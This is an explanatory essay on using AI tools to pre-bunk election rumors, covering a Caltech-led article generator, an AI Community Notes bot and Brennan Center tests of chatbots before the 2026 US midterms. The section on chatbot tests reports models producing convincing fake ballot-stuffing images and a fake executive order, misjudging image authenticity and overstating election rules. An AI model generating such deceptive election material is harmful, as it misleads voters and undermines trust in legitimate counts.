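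A nonprofit network, the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, planned its own virtual situation room for the midterms. But Parks (2026) reported in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* that the network had lost its federal funding and that its membership had fallen below 20 percent of its earlier level. Also, the room was meant for sharing information about physical and cyber threats, so rumors would have been a minor concern at most.

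### Whom would voters believe?

Unlike the participants, real voters have to choose to open a pre-bunk, and they will probably check who published it before deciding whether to believe it. The August experiment didn't vary the publisher, so it doesn't show who should publish pre-bunks.

The article would also compete with everything else the voter reads. Nathan Walter, a communications scholar at Northwestern University, made this point about Carey and colleagues' experiments when he told Scientific American, "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had." The comparison may be a little unfair to a pre-bunk that answers the one rumor a voter is about to see, but it describes well why the effect on general trust was so small.

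The federal government would be an awkward messenger even if the CISA page came back. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary, Markwayne Mullin, voted in Congress against certifying the 2020 result. Matt Crane, a former Republican clerk who runs the association of Colorado's county clerks, says the department's lead elections official, Heather Honey, has a long history of spreading election misinformation. He told Parks that federal officials "are not trusted partners anymore." Stephan Lewandowsky, a leading inoculation researcher, told Scientific American that the federal government was no longer acting in good faith on elections.

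Voters may see it differently from these officials and experts, though. Many Republicans who distrusted CISA under Joe Biden might believe it under Trump. A statement from the current administration that machines had counted the votes correctly could be unusually persuasive, for the same reason as the statements by Republican politicians that Carey and colleagues tested. But the administration would have to be willing to make it. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the president and his administration repeat many of the falsehoods themselves.

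Local election offices are probably the best choice for most rumors. They know the procedures, and long before 2026 voters had more confidence in their local count than in the national one. But some election officials are also politicians. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Democratic secretary of state, was running for governor in June 2026. Even if a pre-bunk from her office were accurate, a Republican voter could reasonably notice that she had an interest in people trusting the result.

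### Who decides what is false?

Whoever pre-bunks a specific rumor must first decide that it is false. In an article on earlier inoculation experiments, Gizmodo asked who that should be. It could be the government, a company like Google or a panel of academics, but each would face the distrust of official accounts that is much of the reason misinformation spreads.

In the article's example, the US State Department announced shortly before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that Russia was preparing a staged video, with actors and pyrotechnics, to blame Ukraine for attacks on civilians. An Associated Press reporter openly doubted the claim, and the video never appeared. The warning may have made Russia abandon the plan, or there may have been no such plan. The public couldn't tell which, so anyone who believed the warning had to take the government's word for it.

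Jon Roozenbeek, who worked on the inoculation experiments, replied that "we're not telling people what's true and what isn't." That is a good defense of a video about scapegoating, which leaves viewers to judge each claim. It doesn't apply to the Caltech-led articles, which tell readers that a rumor is false and could hardly counter it otherwise.

These articles would work better if they gave evidence that readers can check. A state can publish its rule on placeholder birth dates and the number of records affected, so that a skeptical reader can look them up without trusting the office's judgment. Claims about procedure are easier to check this way than claims about secret intentions, which is another reason to prefer explanations over denials.

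Supporters can also point out that a pre-bunk answers a rumor without removing it. Much of the anger at CISA concerned its work helping officials monitor social media, which sometimes led to requests that companies take posts down. CISA had moved away from that practice by the time Trump returned, particularly after a critical congressional report in 2023, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025). The difference between answering rumors and removing them is real, but it evidently didn't satisfy the administration, which took down a page that only published facts.

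The objection is strongest when a rumor turns out to be partly true, and DiResta says rumors are potent because some of them do. The 2020 counting error in Antrim County, for example, was real. If an election office had put out a pre-bunk on election night calling the reports baseless, it would have been wrong about the error, and fewer people would have believed it afterward when it said, correctly, that nobody had rigged the count.

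An office can reduce this risk by describing how it catches mistakes instead of promising that there won't be any. CISA's page mostly took this approach. If officials later find an error, the earlier article is still accurate because it told readers how errors are caught. The Caltech-led format, which exaggerates a rumor and then firmly refutes it, is wrong for a claim that officials are still investigating. A short notice saying what the office knows, what it is checking and when it will report back would be better.

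An official could also deliberately misuse the tool by entering an embarrassing but accurate news story as a rumor before it comes out. The tool would then write an article that caricatures the story and warns readers about people who might mislead them. Review by an outsider, especially someone from the other party, would help.

### A bot that needs agreement from both sides

DiResta has tried a different way to settle who decides. In 2026, she built an AI bot that writes fact-checking notes on election claims for Community Notes, a program on the social network X. Users can request a note on any post. Other users write and rate the notes, and X now lets AI write them too. A note appears under the post only if enough raters with differing views agree that it is fair and accurate.

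DiResta's bot watches for requests about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts a note. It uses several language models to sort the requests, write the drafts and check each other's output. DiResta approves every note before it goes to the raters because she considers the system too immature to run alone.

The two tools have nearly opposite strengths. A note appears on the post that contains the rumor, so it reaches people looking at the claim, while a pre-bunk needs its own audience. Agreement across political lines should also make a note harder to dismiss as partisan. But a note is a debunk, and it can appear after most people have read the post or not appear at all.

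This happened during the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles. A right-wing influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating its California vote counts, and presented the changing numbers as evidence that somebody was rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Musk and others spread the claim. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published explanations. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none got enough agreement from raters to appear.

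The requirement for agreement therefore fails most often on intensely partisan claims, which include most election rumors. The team's tool has no such requirement, so an office can publish whatever it likes, which carries risks. A pre-bunk might have had an advantage on the Los Angeles rumor because California's totals always change for days after an election. An office could have explained this weeks earlier, before there was a candidate to defend, though voters might not have read it.

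DiResta also ran into a problem that would affect any attempt to automate the Caltech-led method further. State and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and so do the social media platforms where officials often post their explanations. Her bot may therefore have to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already said publicly. The Caltech-led tool avoids this problem only because a person supplies the facts. A system that found rumors and wrote pre-bunks by itself would need election offices to give it access to their sites or send it the facts directly.

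Finally, crowdsourcing doesn't remove the platform's influence. DiResta found that the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes belong to X itself.

### What current chatbots can and can't check

The Brennan Center's tests suggest language models are ready for the writing step but not for deciding whether a picture is real. From February to August 2026, its researchers gave six popular chatbots false election claims in text, based on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results. None of the six endorsed the claims, even under pressure, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study.

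They made some errors of detail. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude explained well why this is implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires this. The 2024 pre-bunk on the blue shift contains a similar overstatement about observers, so newer models still sometimes make this kind of mistake.

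The results for images were much worse. Every AI tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, such as an image of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and one of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the chatbots these fakes and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. They failed again after a California law began requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and offer free detection tools.

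In October, the researchers repeated their requests for fake images. ChatGPT had improved and now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. But Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

This matters for pre-bunking because many rumors start with a photograph or video. The Caltech-led tool works with text, so its user has to describe what the image shows and say whether it is genuine. If the user asks a chatbot and gets the wrong answer, the tool will write a fluent article based on the mistake. The article could tell voters that a real video is fake, which is worse than saying nothing. An official should ask the people at the location or trace the original file before writing about an image.

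### The 2026 midterms

The team hoped the midterms would be an opportunity. In Caltech's announcement, Alvarez said AI tools would be particularly helpful against attempts to lower confidence in the vote, and he called deliberate efforts to disenfranchise voters a major concern. The team said it wanted to work with election officials and other government partners.

Both universities announced the paper less than ten weeks before election day on November 3. An election office that first heard of the tool at that point would have had to test it, agree on who would check the drafts, and gather its local facts during its busiest weeks of the year.

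Los Angeles County would be a good place to start, since the foundation that paid for the experiment's data focuses on the area and the county had just faced the Pratt rumor. After the midterms, Alvarez discussed election misinformation on the foundation's podcast with Kathay Feng, a senior official at the county's election office. The Haynes Foundation's *Election Misinformation in the Age of AI* describes the episode as a conversation about how to keep local voters informed amid AI-driven rumors and how AI can help. It doesn't describe the county as a user of the tool.

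An election office could have drafted an article on the public demonstration site without telling anyone, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody used the tool. A larger trial that measured the effect on voters would probably have been announced.
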